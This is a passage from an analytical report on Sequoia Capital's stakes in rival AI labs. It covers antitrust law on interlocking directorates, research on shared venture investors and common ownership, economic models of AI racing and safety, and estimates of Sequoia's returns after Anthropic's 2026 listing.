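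Large asset managers have more reason than Sequoia to worry about antitrust law. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal producers to reduce output. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. The three firms' stakes in the coal companies were far larger than Sequoia's in any AI lab, and the states accused them of pressing for lower output.

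Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, and nobody has to prove that competition suffered. When Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2025, the ban applied only to corporations with more than about $48.6 million in capital and $4.9 million in competing sales. The leading labs easily exceed both thresholds.

American enforcers think section 8 also applies when a firm sends different people to the boards of two competitors. In 2022, directors linked to the private equity firm Thoma Bravo left the board of the software company SolarWinds after the Justice Department objected that the firm also had representatives on the board of a competitor, Dynatrace. Sequoia had seats on the boards of both Stripe and Finix in early 2020, so it may have had a legal reason as well as a moral one to leave Finix's, although Finix may have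 been too small for the ban to apply.

Musk's lawsuit included a section 8 claim about Microsoft and OpenAI. Hoffman had been on Microsoft's board since 2017 and on OpenAI's from 2018 to 2023. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, attended OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer from November 2023 to July 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because both had left their OpenAI board roles before Musk and xAI filed it, and nothing showed that they were likely to return. The judge therefore did not decide whether a non-voting observer can violate section 8.

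No court ordered either departure. Hoffman stepped down to avoid conflicts with Inflection, and Templeton lost her place while enforcers were raising concerns about such arrangements, according to Fortune (2025).

Section 8 does not prevent a firm from having a director at one lab and only shares in the other. BlackRock can keep its executive Adebayo Ogunlesi on OpenAI's board while its funds own Anthropic shares, as long as it has nobody on Anthropic's board.

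The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, has paid more attention to cloud companies than to venture firms. In January 2025 its staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares or a part of future revenue, along with some consultation and exclusivity rights. OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

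The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and for other AI developers to get computing capacity and skilled workers. They also warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The staff did not conclude that any of the deals was illegal. The concern about information would also apply to a venture firm that received two labs' plans, but the other concerns depended on the cloud companies being suppliers, which Sequoia was not.

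### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's listing documents show that it limited the power of some shareholders who might have competing interests. Its prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, held mainly by strategic business partners. These shares generally turn into ordinary voting shares if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction depends on who owns them. Amazon also agreed to cap its stake at 12 per cent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic projected a figure of 14.7 per cent for Amazon after the listing, presumably using a different measure.

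Employees face a stricter rule about rivals. Anthropic created Class E shares for them, which carry votes on a few matters but no claim on profits. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose these shares.

It is not clear whether Anthropic restricted venture firms that own part of OpenAI. The 33 exhibits filed with the prospectus include an investors' rights agreement, where such a term would normally appear. If that agreement followed the NVCA template, investors lost their rights to Anthropic's confidential accounts just before the November 2026 listing but still had to protect what they had already seen. In that case, Sequoia would since have received only the information Anthropic gives all shareholders, and OpenAI would have had less reason to call the investment non-passive.

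## Does sharing an investor harm the companies or competition between them?

Nobody appears to have measured how sharing a venture investor affects AI labs, so the evidence comes from other industries. Researchers studying medical device and drug companies found that a shared investor can hurt one of the companies it backs, mainly when the investor favours the other or owns a large stake. Among start-ups in general, companies that share an investor seem to do better on average. As a small shareholder with no known board seat, Sequoia may still learn useful secrets, but it has little power to change what a lab does.

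### Leaks of confidential plans

In an article that PoweredByAI republished in February 2026, TechCrunch asked which company an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic is loyal to, given that each may share confidential information with the investor.

Sandeep Aggarwal faced the same question when an investor in ShopClues, the Indian online marketplace he founded, also backed Snapdeal. The investor, Nexus Venture Partners, argued that the two companies were not direct rivals, but Snapdeal later became a competing marketplace. Aggarwal told Analytics India Magazine that Nexus's investment in Snapdeal had worried him, though he did not accuse Nexus of leaking anything. He advised founders to negotiate limits on what an investor may see if it backs a rival.

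Ashish Fafadia, a partner at the Indian firm Blume Ventures, replied in the same article that a venture firm should assign competing investments to different partners and keep "near-perfect Chinese walls" between them. Fred Wilson, however, doubted that such walls existed.

Kyle Stanford of PitchBook gave a different answer in *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, a June 2026 WIRED article. He thought conflicts mattered less at the labs because each investor owned such a tiny share, and so had less influence and saw less internal information. He is surely right about influence, but 1 per cent of Anthropic was worth billions of dollars, and an investor with that much at stake might well have negotiated to see the accounts.

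Leaks by investors are hard to prove. Eldar and his co-author Jillian Grennan cite a Delaware case in which the security company Alarm.com accused a former investor, ABS Capital Partners, of using confidential information from its boardroom to help another company. The court dismissed the complaint in 2018.

The best evidence is indirect. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015) covers all 147 venture-backed American start-ups founded between 1986 and 2007 that made devices for minimally invasive surgery. The researchers counted how many of each company's devices the Food and Drug Administration approved each year, and checked whether the company shared a venture investor with a competitor. They controlled for age, location, funding, patents and the number of investors.

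Sharing an investor with one competitor was associated with 30 per cent fewer approvals a year. The size of the difference depended heavily on which company the investor seemed to prefer.

| Start-up's position | Change in yearly approvals with one shared-investor tie |
|---|---|
| All start-ups | 30% fewer |
| Investor had funded the rival in more rounds | 55% fewer |
| Investor had funded this start-up in more rounds | Almost no change |
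| Investor was closer to the rival geographically | 56% fewer |
| Investor was closer to this start-up geographically | 21% more |

This is consistent with investors passing information to their favourites, but it could also be that investors put less money into weak companies, which win fewer approvals anyway. To test this second explanation, Pahnke and colleagues repeated the analysis using only start-ups that had raised money before they had any patents, when outsiders could hardly judge their quality. The results were largely the same.

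The researchers also looked for evidence that information had passed between the companies. After competitors came to share an investor, they cited each other's patents more than four times as often as before. Citations between companies that did not compete rose less than threefold. Industry insiders said in interviews that the valuable leaks concerned product design and how to get a device approved by the regulator. All the venture capitalists interviewed acknowledged that some firms backed competitors but denied that their own firm did.

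The study has no direct evidence of leaks, and an investor who neglected one company in favour of another could produce much the same pattern without leaking anything. The researchers treated two companies as competitors if they worked in the same branch of medicine, such as cardiology, although a pacemaker does not compete with every other heart device. When they matched start-ups that came to share an investor with similar ones that did not, the loss was only marginally significant, in a sample of 420 company-years.

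Sharing an investor with a rival was associated with more harm when the investors had better reputations. Start-ups that shared an investor had 35 per cent fewer approvals when the investors' average reputation score was 25 out of 100, and almost 80 per cent fewer when it was 75. The researchers had expected the opposite, because investors with better reputations have more to lose. A respected investor's help is more valuable, so a start-up may lose more when that help goes elsewhere. The result gives founders little reason to assume that a famous firm is safer.

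Investors in device start-ups often sat on the board and suggested changes to the product. As far as is publicly known, Sequoia did not have that role at OpenAI or Anthropic. A large investor might receive a lab's accounts and budget, which would show how much computing capacity the lab planned to buy or how fast its sales were growing, but probably not how it trained its models. A rival could use the budget to set prices or time a fundraising round, but it would be less useful for copying a product, which is the kind of harm the device study was designed to measure.

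### Favouring one company over another

Aggarwal also questioned whether a venture firm could be equally committed to two rivals. Even an investor that passes on no secrets may stop funding one of them if it decides that company will lose.

Suppose an investor owns 20 per cent of each of two start-ups with similar drugs. The trailing company needs another $100 million for trials. Its drug would then be worth $150 million, but $120 million of that would come from patients who would otherwise have used the leader's drug. Carrying on would gain the trailing company $50 million but leave the two companies $70 million worse off combined, so the shared investor would rather it stopped.

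Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, used data on individual drug projects at pharmaceutical start-ups to study how companies responded when a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. They found that if the two companies shared a venture investor, the one that was behind became less likely to advance its own project and less likely to get more venture money. The investor may also get some value from the company that is behind by steering it towards a different drug, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

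Stopping a project hurts its founder, but it doesn't always hurt everyone else. The effect was stronger where research cost more, which suggests that investors wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. It was also stronger where there was already little competition, which suggests that they wanted more market power for the surviving drug. Taylor and colleagues concluded that shared ownership both benefited and harmed society.

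In an earlier version of the study, Li, Liu and Taylor reported that 39 per cent of the start-ups shared a venture firm with a close competitor, but that this harmed competition only in markets with few competitors and where venture firms had larger stakes. The comparison is also open to doubt, because investors do not choose companies at random. A firm that backs two similar projects may know more about the science than other investors, and may stop funding the second because it is worse.

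AI labs duplicate a great deal of expensive work, so someone who owned all of them might well want one to stop. Sequoia could not bring that about by withholding money from Anthropic, which had plenty of other investors. A drug start-up, by contrast, can fail if its main investor refuses to pay for the next trial.

The order in which a venture firm invests seems to matter too. Leccese found that start-ups whose investor had already backed a competitor raised more money than start-ups that shared no investor with a competitor. The company that the investor had backed first usually did worse, unless both investments came in the same year. A venture firm may learn about a market from its first company and then use that knowledge to pick a better one. Sequoia backed OpenAI first, so on this evidence OpenAI had more reason to object than Anthropic. But OpenAI had no trouble raising money afterwards,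 so any disadvantage was hard to see.

Eldar and Grennan studied about 15,000 venture-backed start-ups between 1995 and 2018 and found that sharing an investor benefited start-ups on average. If shared investors only moved money and knowledge from one company to another, the gains and losses might roughly cancel out. Investors may choose companies that would have succeeded anyway, so instead of just comparing companies that shared an investor with those that did not, the researchers relied on the laws permitting corporate opportunity waivers, which eight states adopted between 2000 and 2016.

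After a state changed its law, start-ups incorporated there became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share a venture investor with another company in their industry. Researchers used this increase to estimate the effect of sharing an investor. Start-ups that shared one were associated with 1.14 more funding rounds, a large effect when the median start-up raised only two. These start-ups were also more likely to go public or be acquired, and less likely to fail.

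The method works only if the new laws affected start-ups solely by encouraging shared investment. Eldar and Grennan checked this with several tests, such as leaving out start-ups first incorporated in Delaware, but acknowledged that they could not rule out other causes. Shared investment may already have been rising before the laws changed. The study also covers many companies that share an industry but aren't direct rivals. A maker of payroll software and a maker of design software, for example, can both benefit from an investor who understands software. The study therefore gives founders less evidence about direct rivals than the research on surgical devices does.

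Eldar and Grennan found little or no effect on start-ups that had no venture investor on their board. The gains were larger when the investor's director also sat on other boards, so they concluded that directors carried useful information between companies. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic should gain little from sharing Sequoia as an investor.

### Weaker competition

An investor who owns shares in two rivals might want them to compete less. Jing argued in the competition policy publication ProMarket that investments and partnerships among the largest AI companies could weaken their reasons to compete, even though the market looks lively. The article was mainly about big companies such as Nvidia, but its argument applies in principle to any shared owner.

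Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices. It gains $1 billion in value by winning customers, and Anthropic loses $1.5 billion because it has fewer customers and has to cut its own prices. An investor who owned only OpenAI shares would be pleased, but one who owned 1 per cent of each company would gain $10 million on OpenAI, lose $15 million on Anthropic, and wish OpenAI had left its prices alone.

This preference is the same for equal stakes of any size. An investor with 10 per cent of each company would simply have ten times as much money at stake. Unequal stakes can change the preference. If Sequoia had 1 per cent of Anthropic and still only the 0.1 per cent of OpenAI that it first bought, it would lose $14 million from OpenAI's price cut. But it would gain $8.5 million if Anthropic made the same cut and the companies' gains and losses were reversed. It would therefore want Anthropic to compete hard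 and OpenAI to hold back. Sequoia bought more OpenAI shares after 2021, so its real preference was probably less lopsided.

An investor's preference for weaker competition affects a company only if the investor can persuade its managers to compete less aggressively with a rival, or if the managers' pay rewards them for doing so.

The best-known evidence that shared investors can weaken competition comes from airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) examined American carriers, many of which had the same fund managers among their largest shareholders. It tracked each route over time and found that fares rose as ownership of the airlines flying it overlapped more. It estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

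Fund managers might have bought airline shares because they expected fares to rise. To check for this, the researchers separately examined the overlap in ownership created when BlackRock bought a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, in 2009. BlackRock did not make that purchase because of fares on particular routes, and the researchers still found the link between ownership and fares.

Tecu (2021), in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*, described the original paper as potentially the first evidence that this common pattern of ownership was harming competition. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone disagreed, arguing that it had no such effect in the airline industry. The paper's measure combined who owned the airlines with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. From placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, they concluded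 that passenger shares, not ownership, explained the paper's result. Azar and colleagues rejected those tests, and economists have not settled the matter.

In a later paper, *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar and Xavier Vives found higher fares where investors owned several airlines, but lower fares where airlines' investors also owned companies in other industries. Someone who owns shares in both an airline and a hotel chain has a reason to want cheap flights. Overlapping ownership by the three biggest fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares, while overlap among other shareholders was associated with higher ones. On some routes, the combined effect was lower fares.

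Even if the original airline result is right, it is weak evidence about Sequoia. The big fund managers each voted several per cent of an airline's shares, and their votes helped choose its directors. At Anthropic, the founders and a trust hold the power to choose directors, so a venture firm with 1 per cent could ask the company to raise its prices but could not force it to. Amazon and Google have more ways to influence Anthropic, even without votes, because they are major suppliers.

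Shared owners can also affect how much companies spend on research. Anton, Ederer and colleagues (2024) note that an inventor often gets only part of the benefit of an invention, because other companies copy it or build on it. An owner with shares in all of them captures more of the benefit and so has more reason to fund the research, but has less reason if the new product would mostly take customers from a rival. The working-paper version, *Innovation*, tests this on companies and reports that shared ownership is associated with more innovation when their technologies are similar and less when their products are. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar technologies and similar products, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

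### Speed and safety

Less competition between AI labs might not be a bad thing if competition makes them careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that competition makes the trade-off between speed and safety harder, and notes that there is little evidence on how well the labs' voluntary safety measures work in the long run. A shared investor would lose money if any of its labs caused a disaster that damaged the whole industry, so it might want them all to be more careful than each would choose to be on its own.

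Economists have not tested this idea, but their models of the AI race help show how much influence an investor would need. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three labs moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. In the model, going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but it also leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of every lab.

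In his main example, racing labs take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research spending, chosen to maximise the labs' joint value, lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the shared rule cuts it to about 4 per cent.

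The gap comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for waiting another month. Gan calls this the hurdle and measures it as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. For a racing lab the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, Gan's numbers give 8.3 per cent. A common rule makes the labs stop for only r, or 0.25 per cent. There are two reasons for the difference. Each racing lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others, and each hopes to take the prize from them.

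A shared owner would care about both of these things. Gan does not discuss shared investors, but his equations can be extended to include them. Let λ be the value that each lab places on a dollar belonging to a rival, compared with a dollar of its own. The hurdle then becomes

[Nr + (1 − λ)κ(N − 1)π] ÷ [1 + λ(N − 1)]

If λ is zero, this is Gan's racing hurdle, and if λ is one, it is the hurdle under a common rule.

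| Value placed on a rival's dollar (λ) | Hurdle for one more month of delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| 1 cent | 8.0% |
| 50 cents | 2.3% |
| 1 dollar | 0.25% |

A shared owner who fully controlled all three labs would slow them down a lot, but one who could only get each lab to value a dollar of a rival's profit at one cent would barely affect them. Even one cent may overstate the influence of a 1 per cent shareholder, because founders who control a lab and own nothing in its rivals have no financial reason to value those rivals' profits at all, whatever their small investors would like.

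An investor might instead help the labs trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of companies racing under a shared risk of disaster, describes a case where each company would stop if it knew the others had stopped. When the companies cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for another to stop first. An investor who saw confidential information from two labs might know whether both had slowed down. But it could not tell either lab without breaching its duty of confidentiality, and helping competitors agree on a slower pace could raise antitrust problems.

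In theory, leaks might even reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, because none can get ahead. This only works if the sharing is complete and immediate, so an investor who occasionally leaked a detail to one rival would not have the same effect, and might just help that rival catch up.

Shared investors could also speed up the race by supplying money. If investors had to choose one lab each, some labs might raise less or disappear. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, companies put more into speed when the same total resources are spread over more of them. Giving each company more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence,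 but does not always increase the danger. Gan also finds that adding labs increases the pressure to race. In his example, the hurdle rises from 5.0 per cent with two labs to 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four.

By backing several labs, dozens of investors have therefore probably sped up the race more than their shared interest in safety has slowed it. Sequoia contributed little to this, because demand for the February round was so strong that Anthropic could very likely have replaced Sequoia's money.

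## How has the investment turned out?

By early December 2026, the Anthropic shares Sequoia bought in February had roughly quadrupled in value on paper, and a larger batch it bought in May had nearly doubled. Together they reportedly cost about $3 billion and were worth roughly $7 billion. Investors who had backed Anthropic earlier did much better. Sequoia's OpenAI shares also gained, and xAI, the other rival lab it had backed, became part of SpaceX, which now sells computing capacity to Anthropic.

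### The second purchase

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced its Series H round, which raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. Sequoia co-led the round with Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks. Alfred Lin said in the announcement that both start-ups and big companies were using Claude for complex work, and that it was learning how businesses operate.

Each of the four lead investors put in more than $2 billion, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Sequoia declined to comment. The round, which Sequoia helped fund, valued Anthropic above OpenAI, another Sequoia holding, for the first time.

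According to an August account relayed by TMTPost, Sequoia's partners discussed adding $1 billion to their Anthropic investment and eventually agreed on $2.5 billion. That amount is consistent with Bloomberg's figure from May and with The Information's, which Shopifreaks gives as more than $2 billion.

In May, Sequoia paid 127 per cent more per share than it had in February. But Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown even faster, from $14 billion to $47 billion, so the pre-money valuation fell from 25 times revenue to about 19 times.

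### The $10 billion that Sequoia raised

Sequoia raised $10 billion from its limited partners for two of its funds, which invest in many companies. Some web pages mistakenly report that figure as its investment in Anthropic.

In April, Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia’s New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026) reported a new expansion fund, about twice the size of the previous one, for the firm's latest-stage investments in America and Europe. The August report gave a total of $10 billion for the growth and expansion funds and described this as the first fundraising under Lin and Pat Grady, so the roughly $7 billion reported in April is probably part of that total.

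TechTimes' *Sequoia's New Leaders Bet $10B That AI Needs Factories, Not Just Software* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the partners' discussion in May but says it ended in a commitment of about $10 billion to Anthropic. The article later says that only part of the $10 billion goes to Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’*, correctly describes a wider strategy that includes robotics, energy and defence, but calls the $10 billion Sequoia's biggest investment ever.

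Sequoia has not announced which fund paid for the Series H shares. If the expansion fund paid for all of them, it put more than a third of its $7 billion into one company, the kind of concentration Roelof Botha had warned about. The firm's limited partners may have been more willing to accept this because of their recent payouts. By August, Sequoia had returned over $5 billion to them that year, not counting anything from SpaceX, according to TMTPost.

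### The stock market listing

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each before they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

The final amount was higher. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. The 15 per cent increase matches the usual option for banks running an IPO to sell extra shares. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees.

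The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, up 17 per cent on the IPO price. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school, told Newsweek that the gain was about average for an American IPO and showed little about demand for AI. On Friday the shares fell to $88.91. The Nasdaq lost 10 per cent that week, its worst week since early 2020.

The following week the price fell as low as $73.85, below what IPO investors had paid. It recovered to $106.45 by the close on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports that it rose a further 8.3 per cent to a record close on 3 December.

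Anthropic's latest available share price is $114.44, from the morning of 4 December in New York. 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports that the shares touched $124.17 that day before dropping sharply to 5.45 per cent below the previous close, which must have been about $121. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December, when funds that track the index will have to buy its shares.

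### Why published market values differ

News reports put Anthropic's value at $1.27 trillion to more than $2 trillion in its first two days of trading. Much of the difference comes from how the shares are counted.

Shares outstanding are shares that already exist. A fully diluted count adds shares the company may have to issue later, mostly to employees. Many of Anthropic's employees hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Cameron reports that they held about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, plus over 1.1 billion other share awards. Someone who can buy an $83 share for $2.91 will almost certainly do it, so the fully diluted count is the better guide to how much of the company each share represents.

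Dividing the published values by the share price gives about 13.1 billion shares outstanding and 18 billion fully diluted, though these reports don't state either count directly. Employee options and awards account for around 2.9 billion of the difference. The rest may be shares reserved for future awards or classes of shares that the lower count leaves out.

| Share price | Value of shares outstanding | Fully diluted value |
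|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (IPO price) | $1.08 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $97.17 (19 November close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $88.91 (20 November close) | $1.16 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| $114.44 (4 December, morning) | $1.5 trillion | $2.06 trillion |

Anthropic's shares fell by 13 per cent from the opening price to the close on the first day. Cameron writes that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion that day and fell to $1.27 trillion by the close. That would be a drop of more than a third, but the $2 trillion figure evidently uses the fully diluted share count, while the $1.27 trillion figure uses shares outstanding.

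### What Sequoia's shares are worth

Sequoia's gain on each purchase is the current share price divided by the price it paid. Sequoia paid $259.14 and then $589.01 a share, and the shares later sold to the public for $83. Anthropic must have split its stock in between, giving shareholders several new shares for each old one, so the earlier prices can't be compared directly with the later one.

The ratio was almost certainly ten to one. At $589.01 a share, the $965 billion valuation implies 1.64 billion shares after Series H. At $83 a share, a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares after the IPO. Without the new shares Anthropic had just sold, the total is 16.6 billion, about ten times the number after Series H.

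Another investor's reported return supports this. Notable Capital bought shares in Anthropic's Series E round in March 2025, when the main price was $56.09, according to Forge. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, puts Notable's paper return at around 15 times its investment. With a ten-for-one split, Notable paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share, and $83 is 14.8 times that.

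Sequoia therefore paid the equivalent of $25.91 a share in February and $58.90 in May. The table shows the estimated value of its shares, assuming it invested $0.5 billion in February and $2.5 billion in May. The price multiples are fairly reliable, but the dollar amounts are less so because the February sum is a guess based on the reported totals.

| Share price | February purchase ($0.5 billion) | May purchase ($2.5 billion) | Total |
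|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | $1.6 billion (3.2 times) | $3.5 billion (1.4 times) | $5.1 billion |
| $97.17 | $1.9 billion (3.7 times) | $4.1 billion (1.6 times) | $6.0 billion |
| $88.91 | $1.7 billion (3.4 times) | $3.8 billion (1.5 times) | $5.5 billion |
| $114.44 | $2.2 billion (4.4 times) | $4.9 billion (1.9 times) | $7.1 billion |

Even at the low of $73.85, the shares Sequoia bought in May were worth 25 per cent more than it had paid for them. But the estimated value of its whole holding changed by $2.5 billion between that low and the morning of 4 December, as much as Sequoia had invested in May.

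Sequoia made its larger purchase at the higher price. If it had invested the $2.5 billion at the February price, those shares would have been worth $8 billion at the IPO instead of $3.5 billion. But in February, Anthropic's revenue was less than a third of what it was by May, and Sequoia might not have been able to buy that many shares.

Sequoia can't be certain of this profit until it sells. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for a period after an IPO, called a lock-up. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, warns that insider sales and the end of the lock-ups could lower the share price. Tsoukalas was more worried about the business, which had only recently begun to make an operating profit. He said Anthropic had to "grow into a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

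Sequoia may have added to its holding at the IPO. The day before trading began, TMTPost relayed a report that Sequoia, Iconiq, Lightspeed, Accel and Altimeter planned to buy billions of dollars of shares in the offering. Altimeter's chief executive, Brad Gerstner, said his firm's figure was $5 billion. Sequoia's figure is unknown, and the table does not include it.

### Why the reported stake looks too high

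Sequoia's reported stake of about 1 per cent is larger than its reported $3 billion investment would buy. At a $380 billion valuation, $0.5 billion buys 0.13 per cent of the company, and $2.5 billion at $965 billion buys another 0.26 per cent, for a total of about 0.4 per cent before any dilution from the IPO.

Counting only outstanding shares closes part of the gap. Anthropic had about 11.7 billion just before the IPO, and Sequoia's two purchases would have given it 62 million, or just over 0.5 per cent. The simplest explanation is that someone rounded this to the nearest whole number, 1 per cent, though that is a lot of rounding for a stake worth billions of dollars.

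For comparison, the Singaporean fund GIC put over $4.5 billion into Anthropic's Series F, G and H and owned about 1 per cent after the IPO, Le Fil IA reports. Equal investments in the three rounds would have bought about 190 million shares, which is also about 1 per cent of the fully diluted total. Sequoia invested a third less than GIC and missed Series F, when shares cost a quarter of the Series H price. By the same count, it would own about 0.34 per cent.

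Bloomberg and The Information both report that Sequoia invested more than $2 billion of its $3 billion in May. The 1 per cent figure would be right if Sequoia had instead invested nearly all of the money in February. The $10 billion figure comes from confusing Sequoia's fundraising with its investment, though a purchase of that size in May would also have bought about 1 per cent.

Sequoia could also have bought shares from Anthropic employees, or received them when Anthropic acquired a start-up that Sequoia had backed, much as Iconiq came to own part of OpenAI. No report mentions such a deal.

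If Sequoia held one per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares, its stake would have been worth about $15 billion on 4 December, twice the estimate in the table. There is no evidence of other purchases, so Sequoia more likely held between a third and a half of one per cent.

### How earlier backers did

Dina reports from CNBC that, at the IPO price, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock and Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*, at least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money or more.

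John (2026) reports in *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* that the firm turned about $435 million into roughly $7 billion. The multiples below are approximate because the investment totals come from different reports and some are minimums.

| Investor | Reported investment | Approximate value at the IPO | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo | $1 billion | $25 billion | 25 |
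| Sound Ventures | $0.4 billion | $7 billion | 16 |
| Lightspeed | Over $3.5 billion | $25 billion | 7 |
| GIC | Over $4.5 billion | $15 billion | 3 |
| Sequoia | $3 billion | $5 billion (estimate) | 1.7 |

Menlo's multiple may be too high. Its stake was reportedly worth $14 billion in June, and the share price rose only 41 per cent between Series H and the IPO, which would make the stake worth about $20 billion. Menlo may have spent more on shares than the reported $1 billion, or the June figure may have been too low.

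Sequoia's return ranks last mostly because it invested later than the others. A dollar invested at the Series C price of May 2023 was worth $74 by the IPO, and a dollar invested at the Series F price of September 2025, five months before Sequoia first bought, was worth almost $6. Each dollar Sequoia invested in February 2026 was worth $3.20, and each dollar it invested in May was worth $1.41.

Those earlier investors also took much more risk. In April 2024, Bessemer's investors warned in a memo that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets, Dina reports. By the time Sequoia invested, Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue and was preparing to list. Sequoia's February purchase still more than tripled in value in nine months, an unusually large gain for a company already that size, while Menlo had waited years for its return.

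### The OpenAI shares

OpenAI's valuation has risen greatly since Sequoia first invested, and it has kept rising since Sequoia invested in Anthropic. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. At the end of October, *Anthropic Files for IPO, Meta’s $95B Raise, OpenAI at $1.25T* (Dominguez and Tottman, 2026) reported that it was nearing a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

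Sequoia first bought OpenAI shares in 2021, at a $20 billion valuation. In March, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money. Sequoia's first shares could therefore have been worth at most 36.5 times their purchase price, and dilution from the rounds in between will have reduced that multiple. Shares bought at the $260 billion valuation could have been worth at most 2.8 times their purchase price.

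Sequoia's 2021 investment in OpenAI was small, however. If Sequoia invested about $20 million, that stake was worth no more than $730 million in March, while the estimated profit on Anthropic by December was about $4 billion. Sequoia's later OpenAI purchases could change the comparison, but their total is not public. OpenAI was also still private, so its shares were harder to sell.

Both labs have risen in value so far, so Sequoia would have made money by owning either one alone. It has not yet needed gains from one to make up for the failure of the other.

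### xAI and SpaceX

Sequoia's xAI investment is harder to judge because xAI is no longer a separate company. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took it over and then went public in June 2026. SpaceX had been seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, which cites Reuters. In late November, when Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion, SpaceX was one of six American companies worth more.

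Sequoia presumably received SpaceX shares for its xAI stake, in addition to those it already owned. Neither the size of its xAI investment nor the number of SpaceX shares it received is public. The SpaceX share price also reflects the company's rocket and satellite businesses, so it is a poor measure of how well xAI has done.

SpaceX has also become one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic said in its Series H announcement that it had signed an agreement to use chips in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI data centres. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports a price of $1.25 billion a month, disclosed in SpaceX's listing documents. That is $15 billion a year, almost a third of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in May.

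PitchBook (2026) points out that the supplier within SpaceX is its xAI division, which competes directly with Anthropic. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. PitchBook estimates that moving Anthropic's work elsewhere in an emergency would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

This gives Sequoia a conflict between a customer and its supplier as well as between two rivals. If SpaceX charged Anthropic another $1 billion a year, SpaceX would gain what Anthropic lost. Sequoia would gain overall if it owned a larger percentage of SpaceX than of Anthropic, which is plausible given how long it has backed Musk. But if SpaceX ended the contract to help its own chatbot, it would lose a very large customer and Anthropic would have to find new capacity quickly, so Sequoia could lose on both investments.

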